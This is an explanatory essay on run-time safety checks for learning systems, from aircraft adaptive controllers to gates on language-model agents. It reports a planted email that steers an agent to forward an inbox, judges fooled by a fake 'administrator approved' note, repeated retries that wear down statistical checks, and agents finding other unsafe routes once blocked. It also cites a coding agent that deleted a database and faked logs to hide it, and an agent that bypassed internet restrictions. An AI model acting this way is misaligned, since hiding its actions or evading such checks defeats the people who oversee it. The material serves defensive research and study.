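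The system flew 65 times, starting in December 1961. Pilots rated it about the same as the fixed-gain system in most phases of flight, but preferred it for flights out of the atmosphere, partly because it damped the aircraft's oscillations earlier during re-entry. It also worked despite changes to the aircraft, such as a half-inch layer of experimental heat-shield material on one side of the tail. In a simulator, it gave acceptable handling with aerodynamics that made the unaided aircraft impossible to control.

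The system's weakness was that it set its gain by monitoring an oscillation that other signals could mimic or hide. Electrical noise and sharp commands from the pilot could look like the oscillation, so the system lowered the gain when the pilot needed a strong response. Large, slow signals saturated the electronics and hid the real oscillation, so the gain rose past the stable value. The tail could move at no more than 26 degrees per second. When the oscillation required faster movement, the tail lagged behind the commands and the oscillation sustained itself. On two flights, the pilot briefly lost control in roll because pitch and roll used the same tail surfaces and the pitch commands had taken all the available movement.

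Major Michael Adams piloted the aircraft's last flight on 15 November 1967. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs it second by second. Starting one minute after launch, electrical arcs from the motor of an onboard experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and the loss of his pitch and roll dampers, while the ground controller kept telling him that the flight looked good. The plane drifted to the right. Adams switched to direct control of the thrusters, but the evidence indicates that he forgot the required step of disengaging the adaptive system.

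According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014), the plane went out of control at an altitude of about 70 km and close to Mach 5. It spun three times and came out of the spin in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later, the adaptive system went into the known instability and drove the tail back and forth at its maximum rate. The plane began to break up 17 seconds after that.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft, and that disengaging the system would probably have prevented them. They blame the adaptive system for only part of the accident. Nobody had tested the experiment's equipment for high-altitude conditions, and they think Adams could very likely have recovered if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy,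 Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the first and only fatal flight accident of a crewed aerospace vehicle with adaptive flight control.

The X-15 shows why limits on a learner's parameters may not limit its behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the control loop becomes unstable when the gain multiplied by the tail's effectiveness exceeds 5. A gain of 0.5 is then stable at the top of the flight, where the effectiveness is below 10. If the effectiveness rises to 20 during re-entry, any gain above 0.25 is unstable, so a fixed maximum of 0.5 no longer prevents instability. An enforcer would have needed a limit that changed with the aircraft's state, or a way to detect the oscillation and disengage the system without action by the pilot.

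The adaptive system had flown 64 times without losing the aircraft, which was also weak evidence that it was safe. Even if those flights had been independent trials under identical conditions, they would not have ruled out, at the 95 per cent confidence level, a loss rate as high as one flight in 22.

Engineers continued to work on adaptive flight control. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the system's behaviour on the last flight in a detailed simulation and used what they learned to design an adaptive controller with a proof. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes plans for an adaptive controller on the Space Launch System rocket that borrows concepts from the X-15.

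### A neural network behind a limiter

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System, designed to help pilots control damaged aircraft, put a learning neural network on a modified F-15 fighter. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) describes a network with three parts, for pitch, roll and yaw, and 23 weights in total. It ran alongside an ordinary controller. Whenever the aircraft's response differed enough from the desired one, the learning rule adjusted the weights, up to 80 times per second, and the network added a correction to the controller's commands.

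The engineers limited the learning itself by capping the size of each weight and adding dead zones, ranges of small errors that the learning rule ignored. They set each dead zone to 120 per cent of the largest error they had seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres, so that the network would not keep adapting to minor deviations.

They also had to limit the commands of the network, which ran on a single processor with no backup. In *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009) identify the worst likely failure as a "hardover", a command that moves a control surface rapidly in one direction and keeps it there.

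The first enforcer compared the aircraft's state with a table of limits. One setting allowed angles of attack from −4 to 12 degrees and vertical accelerations from −1 to 2.1 g, while another allowed up to 5 g. If any value left its range, the ordinary controller took over without the network. This did not work against a hardover. In a simulated pitch-up fault, the enforcer disengaged the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a simulated roll fault, the sideways acceleration never reached its limit, so the enforcer did not respond. Waiting for the aircraft to cross the limit in the pitch fault was the same mistake as monitoring whether the car's gap is above zero.

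Larson and colleagues therefore added a "floating limiter", which checks the command before the aircraft has responded to it. It works as follows:

1. The limiter keeps a window of permitted values around the network's recent commands. Inside the window, commands may change as fast as the control surfaces can follow.
2. The window drifts slowly towards the current command. A command that keeps moving in one direction reaches the edge, and the limiter then holds it to the speed of the drift.
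3. While it does so, it tells the network to stop learning and starts a timer.
4. If the command is still at the edge after 0.1 seconds in pitch, or 0.25 seconds in roll or yaw, the limiter disengages the network and the ordinary controller takes over.

With the floating limiter, the same pitch fault produced a peak of about 2.3 g. The engineers then simulated demanding manoeuvres, inserting one hardover per run and moving it half a second later each time, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. In one simulated failure, the load on the forward fuselage exceeded 200 per cent of its design limit without the limiter and stayed well below 80 per cent with it.

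The limiter's settings depended on what corrections the engineers expected a useful network to make. A healthy aircraft needs almost no correction from the network, so the window in pitch could at first drift by only 1 degree per second squared each second. After a tail surface fails, the network has to issue large corrections quickly, so the limiter let the window drift at 50 or 60 times that rate for three seconds before switching to a third setting. The engineers tuned the rates in a simulator for each axis and each type and size of failure. The limiter could still have blocked a legitimate correction after a failure they had not foreseen.

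### What the F-15 flights found

In 2006, two pilots flew the F-15 in formation with another aircraft while the flight computer held the left stabilator still. The stabilators are the two tail surfaces that provide most of the pitch and roll control. With one fixed, a pitch command produces half the expected pitching force and also rolls the aircraft.

The pilots used the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable), to rate how easily they could hold their position. With no failure, both gave a 2. The table shows their ratings with the stabilator fixed at different angles from its normal position.

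| Angle of fixed stabilator | Pilot | Without the network | With the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. The aircraft generally responded better in pitch, and in one case the network reduced the unwanted roll from pitch commands by 30 per cent. But pilot B twice experienced a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other.

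They traced this to the recorded weights from the flight, which included one in the pitch network that had grown large. It reduced the unwanted pitching from roll commands but also gave the aircraft an unusual roll response. In a model with the recorded weights, raising one weight in the roll network to its permitted maximum restored the desired response. The learning rule had not made this change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone, even during the oscillation.

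The dead zone therefore prevented useful learning as well as overreaction. Another weight, in the pitch network, had reached its cap, and a higher cap might have improved pitch control further. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes recommend a smaller dead zone but warn that the system must not become too sensitive. The floating limiter did not help with the oscillation, which was a handling problem, because it only protected the aircraft's structure and the pilot from violent commands.

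These results come from a few short tests with two pilots and an artificial failure. The pilots were also learning during the tests. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 on a later flight, so practice had already provided some of the benefit the engineers expected from the network. Burken, Hanson and colleagues summarize the tests in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. They see potential for adaptive control when damage makes an aircraft unstable, but little or no benefit when a control surface fails.

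### When the enforcer intervenes for no reason

The floating limiter sometimes intervened unnecessarily. In a few simulations of the most severe failures, Larson and colleagues found that it disengaged the network almost immediately or during an ordinary manoeuvre. They repeated those runs with recorded pilot inputs, which compensated for the reduced stability better than the programmed inputs had. According to slides by Bosworth, the only safety disengagements in flight came from very aggressive pilot inputs.

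The US Air Force began to field an automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. The system, which has no learning component, predicts the aircraft's path and takes control if a crash is imminent. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third among its requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and they would switch the system off if it kept pulling them up when they were in no danger.

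Choosing a threshold involves the same conflict. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, He, Schumann and Yu simulated an aircraft taxiing along a runway from various starting positions and headings, using a neural network to estimate its distance from the centre line. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the line, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet. An enforcer set to 30 feet would have interrupted nearly every run, but a limit that is too wide could let an aircraft leave the runway.

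### Learned agents in a jet and in data centres

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that can imitate other aircraft and fly under the control of experimental software. In a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew it. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the team had made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, including close-range mock combat against a crewed F-16, and had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The aircraft had flight limits that could return control to its standard system. Safety pilots on board could also take over, but DARPA reported that they did not need to during the mock combat.

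The programme shows that a team can revise a learned controller quickly when limits constrain it and a fallback is available. The agents learned only between flights, so it provides no evidence about an agent that changes its own policy in mid-air. It also provides little evidence about rare failures. Even if a single unchanged version had flown 21 times without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 13 per cent per flight at the 95 per cent confidence level. The software kept changing, so the evidence about any one version is weaker than that.

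Google's cooling system ran for longer and affected equipment in daily use. In 2016, Google used learned models to recommend settings to human operators. In *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018), Google and its subsidiary DeepMind described a version that applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, it collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system then chose the combination that was predicted to use the least energy while satisfying the operators' safety constraints.

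The cloud system then checked each recommended action against the constraints and discarded any that the networks were too uncertain about. The data centre's own control system checked the remaining actions again before applying them. If communication failed or an action broke a constraint, the cooling switched to ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time. The operators also restricted the system to a narrower range of conditions than the plant could tolerate, accepting smaller savings.

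Google reported that energy savings rose from 12 per cent initially to about 30 per cent after nine months, as more training data accumulated. This is good evidence that a learning component can be useful behind strict checks. However, the figure doesn't separate the effect of continued learning from the effects of changes in season, equipment or the permitted range. A data centre is also easier to protect than an aircraft. It warms up slowly, so a decision every five minutes is often enough, and its existing conventional cooling controller can serve as the fallback.

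### Rules for frozen and learning systems

ASTM International published the standard F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. It covers aircraft functions that are too complex to verify in the usual way, and describes how to bound their behaviour with run-time assurance, as Simplex does. A design by He and colleagues is based on the standard. The design's monitor can draw on trusted external sources such as redundant sensors, and its fallback might navigate by a simpler method or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator. They say the monitor should also have access to a network's internal values if the network keeps learning during operation.

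Aviation authorities, which grant approval, have been more cautious than the industry standard. The 2024 edition of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers models that finish learning before approval and are then frozen, but excludes models that learn in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) similarly distinguishes "learned" AI, which is static when it enters service, from "learning" AI, which continues to change. Developers can complete most of the safety argument for learned AI before release, but learning AI also needs assurance throughout its service life. By this distinction, the X-62A's agents were learned systems during each flight, while the F-15's network was a learning system.

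Medical regulators have gone further in allowing planned changes. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before significantly changing an approved device. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, such a plan describes the intended changes, explains how each will be developed and tested, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer may then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

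Suppose a device detects bone fractures in X-ray images. The plan could allow the manufacturer to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still finds at least 95 per cent of the fractures in a separate test set and raises no more false alarms than before. A change that lets the device detect tumours would fall outside the plan. The guidance covers both automatically and manually installed changes. The plan is in effect an update check that the regulator approves in advance, although it usually relies on statistical tests rather than proofs.

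The EU's AI Act also permits continued learning, with conditions. These apply to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in employment, education and critical infrastructure as well as safety components of many regulated products. Three provisions matter here:

- **Feedback loops.** Article 15 requires providers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. A hiring system that learns from the careers of people it selected, for instance, gets no data about those it wrongly rejected.
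- **Substantial modification.** A change counts as substantial if the provider did not plan it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the Act's requirements, or if it alters the system's intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment.
- **Changes fixed in advance.** Under Article 43, changes to a learning system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

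The law does not specify how precisely a provider must describe a change. One plausible method is to document a certified region of weights and keep all later learning inside it. An assessor would learn very little from a general statement that the system will improve with use.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing safety laws. Civil aircraft remain mainly under aviation law, so the Act's provisions on learning do not directly determine what an aircraft may do.

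### Whether a certified enforcer makes freezing unnecessary

The main argument for freezing a learner is that test results apply only to the version engineers tested. If a thousand aircraft each continue to learn, they will soon have a thousand different controllers, and a safe record for one provides only indirect evidence about the others. Accidents also become harder to investigate, because a controller may have changed since the accident or have reached a state that nobody can reproduce. Good records can reduce this problem. The F-15's recorded weights made it possible to explain the roll oscillation, but only after the flight.

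Supporters of run-time enforcement, such as de Niz and colleagues, reply that the safety argument should rest on the small, verified enforcer, not the learner. Later work on language-model agents states conditions under which developers can replace the learner without a new safety argument. Freezing a controller also carries a safety risk, because if a tail surface jams, the controller keeps using settings that suit an undamaged aircraft.

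The flight records support enforcement, but only for some properties. The F-15's limiter reduced the effect of a hardover whether it came from a programming error, a hardware fault or bad learning. If structural load were the only concern, engineers would have little reason to freeze the network. But the network's learning also made the aircraft harder to control in roll on two tests, without exceeding any enforced limit. To prevent that, engineers would need an enforcer for handling quality, and Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report that they lacked good measures even for the unwanted coupling between pitch and roll.

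An enforcer also has to keep working during the fault it protects against. The X-15's electrical disturbance affected its instruments, telemetry and adaptive controller in the same few minutes. An enforcer that relied on the same power supply and sensors might have failed with them. The F-15's limiter ran in the redundant flight computers, separate from the network's single processor, so a crash of that processor could not disable the limiter.

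Some systems have no suitable fallback, or take no action that an enforcer can check. A limiter can detect a command that would overload a wing, for example, but it can't check whether a scan shows a tumour. The practical choice for systems without a fallback or a checkable action is to freeze each version and test the next one before release, as change control plans usually require. In aircraft and industrial plants, a certified enforcer that keeps load, speed or temperature within limits could justify continued learning. Regulators have not yet settled what evidence they would accept for this, and Zheng and colleagues still listed certification over a system's whole life as an open research problem in 2026.

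## Checks on the actions of language-model agents, 2024 to 2026

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program lets it use tools, such as an email client, a payment service or a command line. The program sends the user's request to the model, which outputs a tool call containing the name of a tool and its arguments. The program executes the call, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, repeating this until the model outputs a message that the task is finished.

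The learning component in a language-model agent is the model, which changes whenever its developer retrains it or the operator replaces it. Verifiers can prove little about networks this large, and operators often cannot access the weights. Most enforcement therefore consists of action checks on tool calls.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why agents' actions need checks. A user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which include summarising recent emails and posting the summary on Slack. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The model may follow this instruction because it arrives in the same text as the emails it has to summarise. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection. The agent also posts the summary as requested, so the user may never notice the attack.

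Training can make a model less likely to follow unsafe instructions. In *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*, Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that training does not guarantee safety and that the software around the model should enforce it. They cite a coding agent that deleted a database during a code freeze and produced false logs to hide the deletion. A program that checks tool calls does not have to rely on the model's own account of its actions.

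### A rule in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for rules of this kind. One of their rules for a household robot reads:

```
rule @stop_pouring_damage
trigger pour
check !is_into_wettable_object
enforce stop
end
```

The trigger is the event that activates the rule, here any plan to pour something. The check is the condition under which the rule intervenes, and the exclamation mark means "not". Before the robot pours, the enforcer looks up the target in a list of objects that may get wet. The robot may water a houseplant, which is on the list, but the enforcer stops it from pouring water on a laptop, which is not. Under other rules, the enforcer asks the user for permission, carries out a substitute action, or tells the model which rule it would have broken and lets it propose something else.

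The condition is a Python function that can use the user's request and everything the agent has done so far. This makes the language flexible, but a rule is only as reliable as its function. If someone adds "keyboard" to the list by mistake, the enforcer will apply the rule correctly and let the robot ruin the keyboard.

Wang and colleagues tested the robot on ten categories of hazardous instructions. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 per cent of the instructions in a category, and with rules it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Twelve rules covered 250 risky cases, and the pouring rule covered 96 of them.

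They also gave a programming agent 750 requests for risky code. It tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. In 58 of the 89 unflagged cases, the agent had not written the flaw it was asked for. Excluding those 58 cases, the rules flagged 91 per cent of the programs. However, the researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one alarm in six was false.

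Evaluating the conditions caused negligible delay. It took 1.1 milliseconds on average for the robot, whose runs lasted about 10 seconds, and 2.8 milliseconds for the programming agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds. Rules that consult the user or a model take much longer.

The researchers wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the same risks they then tested, so the results mainly show what the rule language can express. In a harder test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules after seeing a tenth of the cases, and its rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky code in the rest. For the robot, the paper describes its figure of 95.56 per cent both as precision and as the share of risky cases stopped, so it is unclear how many hazards got through. When the requirement was vague, o1 sometimes wrote a rule that was far too broad. When told to avoid pouring liquids "to prevent unsafe results",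 it banned all pouring, even for watering plants.

A check can also increase task success. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes cases in which blocking a forbidden action improved both safety and the result, because the action would have silently corrupted the data an agent was working on and made the task impossible. But a blocked agent may not know how to continue. In *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a plan, which a program verifies before the first tool call. If the enforcer later blocks an action, the agent can return to the verified plan. The paper reports no policy violations and 1.7 times the average task success of the best competing methods.

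### Rules that change during a task

Progent, built by Shi and colleagues, has a language model write a set of rules for each task and revise it as the agent learns more, because no fixed list of permitted tool calls suits every request. For example, sending an email is appropriate when the user asks the agent to update Alice, but suspicious when the user only wants a summary of unread mail. By default, Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

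The enforcer therefore changes with the data the agent receives. A planted email could persuade the model that writes the rules to allow forwarding the inbox. Progent guards against this with an update check. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that the rules P allow. A revision P′ takes effect immediately only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that it allows nothing the old rules forbade. A solver for logical formulas tests this by searching for a call that only the new rules would allow. If it finds one, the revision needs approval.

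In the Slack example, the agent discovers that the user's name on Slack is "alice". A revision that restricts messages to that name passes automatically, but one that adds permission to send email does not. The reasoning resembles Gordon's proof that deleting a transition from a plan is always safe. It also has the same drawback, because an agent that can only lose permissions may be unable to finish its task.

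Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark in which agents encounter planted instructions while doing office, banking and travel tasks. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent and left task success about the same. In this test the system automatically approved every revision to the rules, to represent a careless user. The 1.0 per cent therefore reflects how well the model wrote the rules, not the solver's guarantee. When people reviewed the rules and rejected inappropriate ones, no attack succeeded. Only 6 per cent of revisions needed approval, so careful review would have taken little work.

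The guarantee also does not ensure that the original rules were good. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's protection depends on correct and complete rules, which are easy to get wrong when people write them by hand. Rules about single calls can also miss a harmful sequence of ordinary calls. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) proposes rules that take earlier steps into account, but these need trustworthy records of where each piece of data came from. Without them, an enforcer cannot determine whether the address in an email came from the user or from an attacker.

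Shi and colleagues also changed the agent's model while keeping the same model to write the rules. The rules reduced successful attacks from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8 to 0.3 per cent with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. These results are encouraging, but tests with a few models cannot guarantee similar results with the next one.

### Trying again until the check fails

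Wan and colleagues, in a draft from September 2026, ask when a safety guarantee holds despite any change to the component that proposes actions. They begin with a common design that fails, in which a statistical check, such as a learned judge, tests each proposal separately and wrongly admits an unsafe one with probability α. If the check rejects a proposal, the agent tries another. Agents often retry this way, and Progent's standard error message includes a request to try other tools or arguments.

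If the agent makes k unsafe proposals and the check's errors are independent, the probability that it admits at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

With α = 0.05, this is 0.40 after 10 proposals and 0.92 after 50. Even an agent that isn't malicious can reach these values if it keeps making different proposals. A new version of the model might make more of them than the version that engineers tested.

The probability of at least one error depends on whether the check's errors are independent. If the check errs on either every proposal or none, the probability stays at 0.05. If it never errs on more than one proposal, the probability is 0.50 after 10 proposals and reaches 1 after 20. Designers could limit the number of attempts and make the check stricter. For example, a limit of 50 attempts, each with an error probability of 0.001, keeps the probability of at least one error at or below 0.05 however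 the errors are related.

Wan and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the gate works out a set of permitted actions at each step without using the agent's proposal. The gate's error probability is the probability that this set contains any unsafe action. If that probability is at most 0.05, retrying cannot raise it, because every attempt must come from the same set. AgentSpec's pouring rule, Progent's list of permitted calls and shields already define sets of this kind. A learned judge that scores each call as it arrives usually has no such guarantee for the whole set.

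### The replacement theorem

In the theorem, an action is "viable" if it keeps the system in the safe set. The first part of the theorem is that, in a single step, the highest probability of executing a nonviable proposal, across all possible proposers, equals the probability that the permitted set contains a nonviable action.

Only actions in the permitted set can be executed, so if every action in the set is viable, no proposer can do damage with its proposals. If the set contains an action that is not viable, a proposer with access to the true state can find and choose it. Certifying the whole set is therefore both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee that holds for every proposer.

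The second part bounds the probability of violating the invariant at any time during a run:

P(violation) ≤ Γ + Σεₜ + η.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the range of states the gate considers possible. εₜ is the probability that the gate's calculation at step t allows an action that is not viable in at least one of those states. The last term, η, covers the remaining risk in the safety case engineers made in advance, including the risk that the fallback fails.

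Suppose, with invented numbers, that Γ is 0.01, η is 0.001 and the calculation has a 0.0001 probability of error at each of 1,000 steps. The bound is then 0.111, and 0.1 of that comes from the calculation. If the calculation is replaced by a deterministic program that always computes the set correctly, the bound falls to 0.011. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend using statistics only to estimate the state and making the admission step deterministic.

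The bound does not depend on the proposer, so developers can retrain or replace it, even during a run, without a new safety argument. However, a worse proposer will trigger the fallback more often and finish fewer tasks. Changes to the gate, its model of the world or the fallback still require a new safety argument.

The theorem relies on two assumptions that are hard to satisfy for language-model agents. One is that no action can bypass the gate. Progent, for example, can run as a separate program between the agent and its tools, but then it cannot check tools built into the agent itself. The assumption also requires that an agent's claims about itself never exempt it from the check. If the gate skipped its calculation when the agent reported high confidence, a dishonest or overconfident agent could get around every other rule. The assumption needs evidence, because restrictions that developers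 believed to be in force failed during training in 2026, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026).

The other assumption is that engineers have certified a fallback that works whenever the gate switches to it, but agents often lack one. For example, stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database could leave some records in the old system and some in the new one. The designers would have to make each step reversible, or allow the first step only when a separate program can finish or undo the whole move.

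The theorem also assumes a single gate. An agent may act through a command line, a browser and a payment service, each with its own check. Wan and colleagues say that the risk calculation would have to be redone for such a system. Their paper contains proofs but no experiments.

### States that the checker cannot tell apart

A gate can certify actions only if it has enough information. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The payment should go through if Bob is the user's son, but Bob might instead be a new employee. If the agent's records fit both cases, a gate that relies on those records alone cannot certify the payment.

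Wan and colleagues describe the difficulty with three numbers:

- α is the probability that the gate permits an unsafe action when Bob is the employee.
- β is the probability that it refuses the payment when Bob is the son.
- δ measures how well the available evidence distinguishes the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two cases give to any possible finding, so it is 0 if the evidence always looks the same and 1 if the gate can always tell them apart.

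They prove that every gate satisfies

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If the records are the same in both cases, δ is 0, and a gate with α = 0.05 must refuse at least 95 per cent of legitimate payments to the son. If better evidence raises δ to 0.6, the gate must still refuse at least 35 per cent. The bound allows a gate that refuses none of these payments only when δ is at least 0.95.

The proof compares how often the gate permits the payment in the two cases. If Bob is the employee, permitting the payment is an error, so the gate does so with probability at most α. The evidence changes the probability of any decision by at most δ, so if Bob is the son, the gate permits the payment with probability at most α + δ. That probability is 1 − β by definition, so rearranging the inequality gives the bound.

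Even a more capable judge would need information beyond these records to overcome this limit, such as the user's answer to "Which Bob?". Designers can also rule out one of the cases in advance, for instance by letting the agent pay only accounts the user has registered. Or the gate can permit only actions that are safe in both cases, such as preparing the payment without sending it. If no such action is useful, the fallback has to take over.

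### When the judge is also a model

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies gates whose rules depend on questions that only a fallible judge can answer. Its example is an email and payments assistant that may not pay any recipient more than a fixed amount per day, send anything after the user revokes access, or email personal information to unapproved recipients.

Ray first assumes that the gate gets a correct answer to every question in its rules. He proves that it can then enforce a policy without blocking any compliant sequence of actions if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has the right kind of memory to recognise every compliant history. The payment limit needs a running total for each recipient and day, and the revocation rule needs one bit. Unlike Ligatti and colleagues' edit automata, such a gate cannot hold back a payment until a later confirmation arrives.

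The rule on personal information also fits this theorem, but only if the gate receives a reliable signal of whether an email contains personal information. In practice, a language model or classifier produces a score, and the gate blocks the email if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless emails. For any given information, each rate of missed violations has a lowest possible rate of false blocks, and no combination of judges using only that information can go below it. Wan and colleagues' bound limits the sum of two such error rates, while Ray's curve gives the exact trade-off when blocking doesn't affect what happens next.

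Designers can choose the threshold with conformal calibration, a statistical method that uses a sample of known violations. The simplest version keeps the probability of an unsafe episode at or below 5 per cent over 20 steps by limiting the miss rate to 0.25 per cent per step. The standard formula then requires at least 399 examples of violations, even if the judge makes no mistakes on them. With fewer examples, the gate must block every action.

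Ray's measurements show the same effect. He had 23 judges score 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones from AgentDojo. The probability that a judge scored a random malicious instruction above a random ordinary one ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, and larger models were not consistently better. When calibrated for a target miss rate of 5 per cent, every judge blocked everything. This is weak evidence about the judges, because each calibration used only half of the 35 malicious instructions and the standard formula needs at least 19 at that target. At a target of 10 per cent, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1 per cent of the malicious instructions but blocked 78 per cent of the ordinary ones.

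The judges were also easy to mislead. Ray added a short note to the malicious instructions claiming that an administrator had already approved them. With the threshold unchanged, this raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges tested. An attacker who can do this at every step removes the guarantee. Over 20 steps, for example, raising the miss rate of each step by 0.2 raises the bound on the probability of an unsafe episode to its maximum of 1.

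Ray then placed two judges in front of a working agent and ran it through 949 episodes with each:

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 45 | 25.4% |
| Judge with 3 billion parameters | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |
| Judge with 7 billion parameters | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |

The smaller judge prevented most attacks by blocking most calls. The larger one reduced task success only slightly, but its effect on attacks could be due to chance.

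In a separate comparison of 389 matched episodes, 29 attacks that had succeeded without a gate failed when the larger judge was used, but 22 that had failed without a gate succeeded. Ray attributes the 22 new successes to feedback, in which a blocked agent does something else that can be worse. Random variation between runs could account for some of them. Even so, recordings of an agent without a gate aren't enough to determine how safe it would be with one, because they don't contain its responses to being blocked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes similar behaviour in customer-service tests, where agents found other unsafe routes after an enforcer blocked the direct one.

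These results limit the practical use of the replacement theorem. Conformal calibration assumes that the violations an agent will propose resemble those in the calibration sample. A retrained model may propose different kinds of violations, so developers would have to recalibrate the judge for each new version. Payment limits and lists of approved recipients don't depend on such a sample and can stay in place when the model changes.

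### Rules that nobody can state exactly

The most important requirement for an agent may be that it does no harm to its user, but nobody can write that as a function that returns true or false. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to free disk space on a database system. It finds a directory called "active" among the backups, takes the name to mean backups still in progress, and deletes the contents, which are the only current restore points. Ordinary access rules would allow this, because the agent has permission to delete files and the command is correctly formed.

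One reply is to replace the general requirement with specific rules, as Gordon did with Asimov's First Law. "Never delete the latest restore point" is exact enough to enforce. Ng and colleagues concede that agents can exploit gaps in formal rules, but argue that the resulting violations are visible and that engineers can fix them within hours, whereas a flaw in what a model has learned may go unnoticed. This argument holds when an agent visibly breaks a rule, but it is less convincing when no rule mentions the harm. If no rule covered backups, the log would record their deletion as a permitted command, and even a quick fix would come too late to save the data.

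Ng and colleagues also want agents to prove what they have done. The surrounding software would accept a programming task as finished only after running the tests itself, and a legal document only after looking up every cited case. Such checks catch false claims of success without requiring a general definition of good work. They are still uncommon; only two of 12 agent systems the researchers examined documented such a requirement. Because these checks come after the action, they can't replace checks made before irreversible actions.

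Another approach asks the model only narrow questions. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model extracts facts from the record, such as whether an email address came from the user or from an untrusted message, and fixed rules then decide whether to allow the call. The extraction can still be wrong, but engineers can measure its errors more easily than those of a model asked whether an action is harmful. Ray's experiments suggest how much reliability depends on the model. He gave language models pairs in which the action was the same but the instruction came from the user in one case and from a tool's output in the other. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised action as riskier in 97 per cent of pairs, one with 3 billion did so in 56 per cent, and one with 0.5 billion did no better than chance.

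For decisions that need judgement, He and Yu use a panel of several models. The models examine each proposed change from different points of view, such as security or database administration. Riskier changes need stronger agreement, and some members can veto a change. In tests based on 500 invented scenarios, a single judge approved 18.5 per cent of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3 per cent. The panel typically took between 1.45 and 4.12 seconds, at least 500 times as long as checking AgentSpec's conditions. That is acceptable for a change to a database but would be slow for an agent that makes hundreds of small calls.

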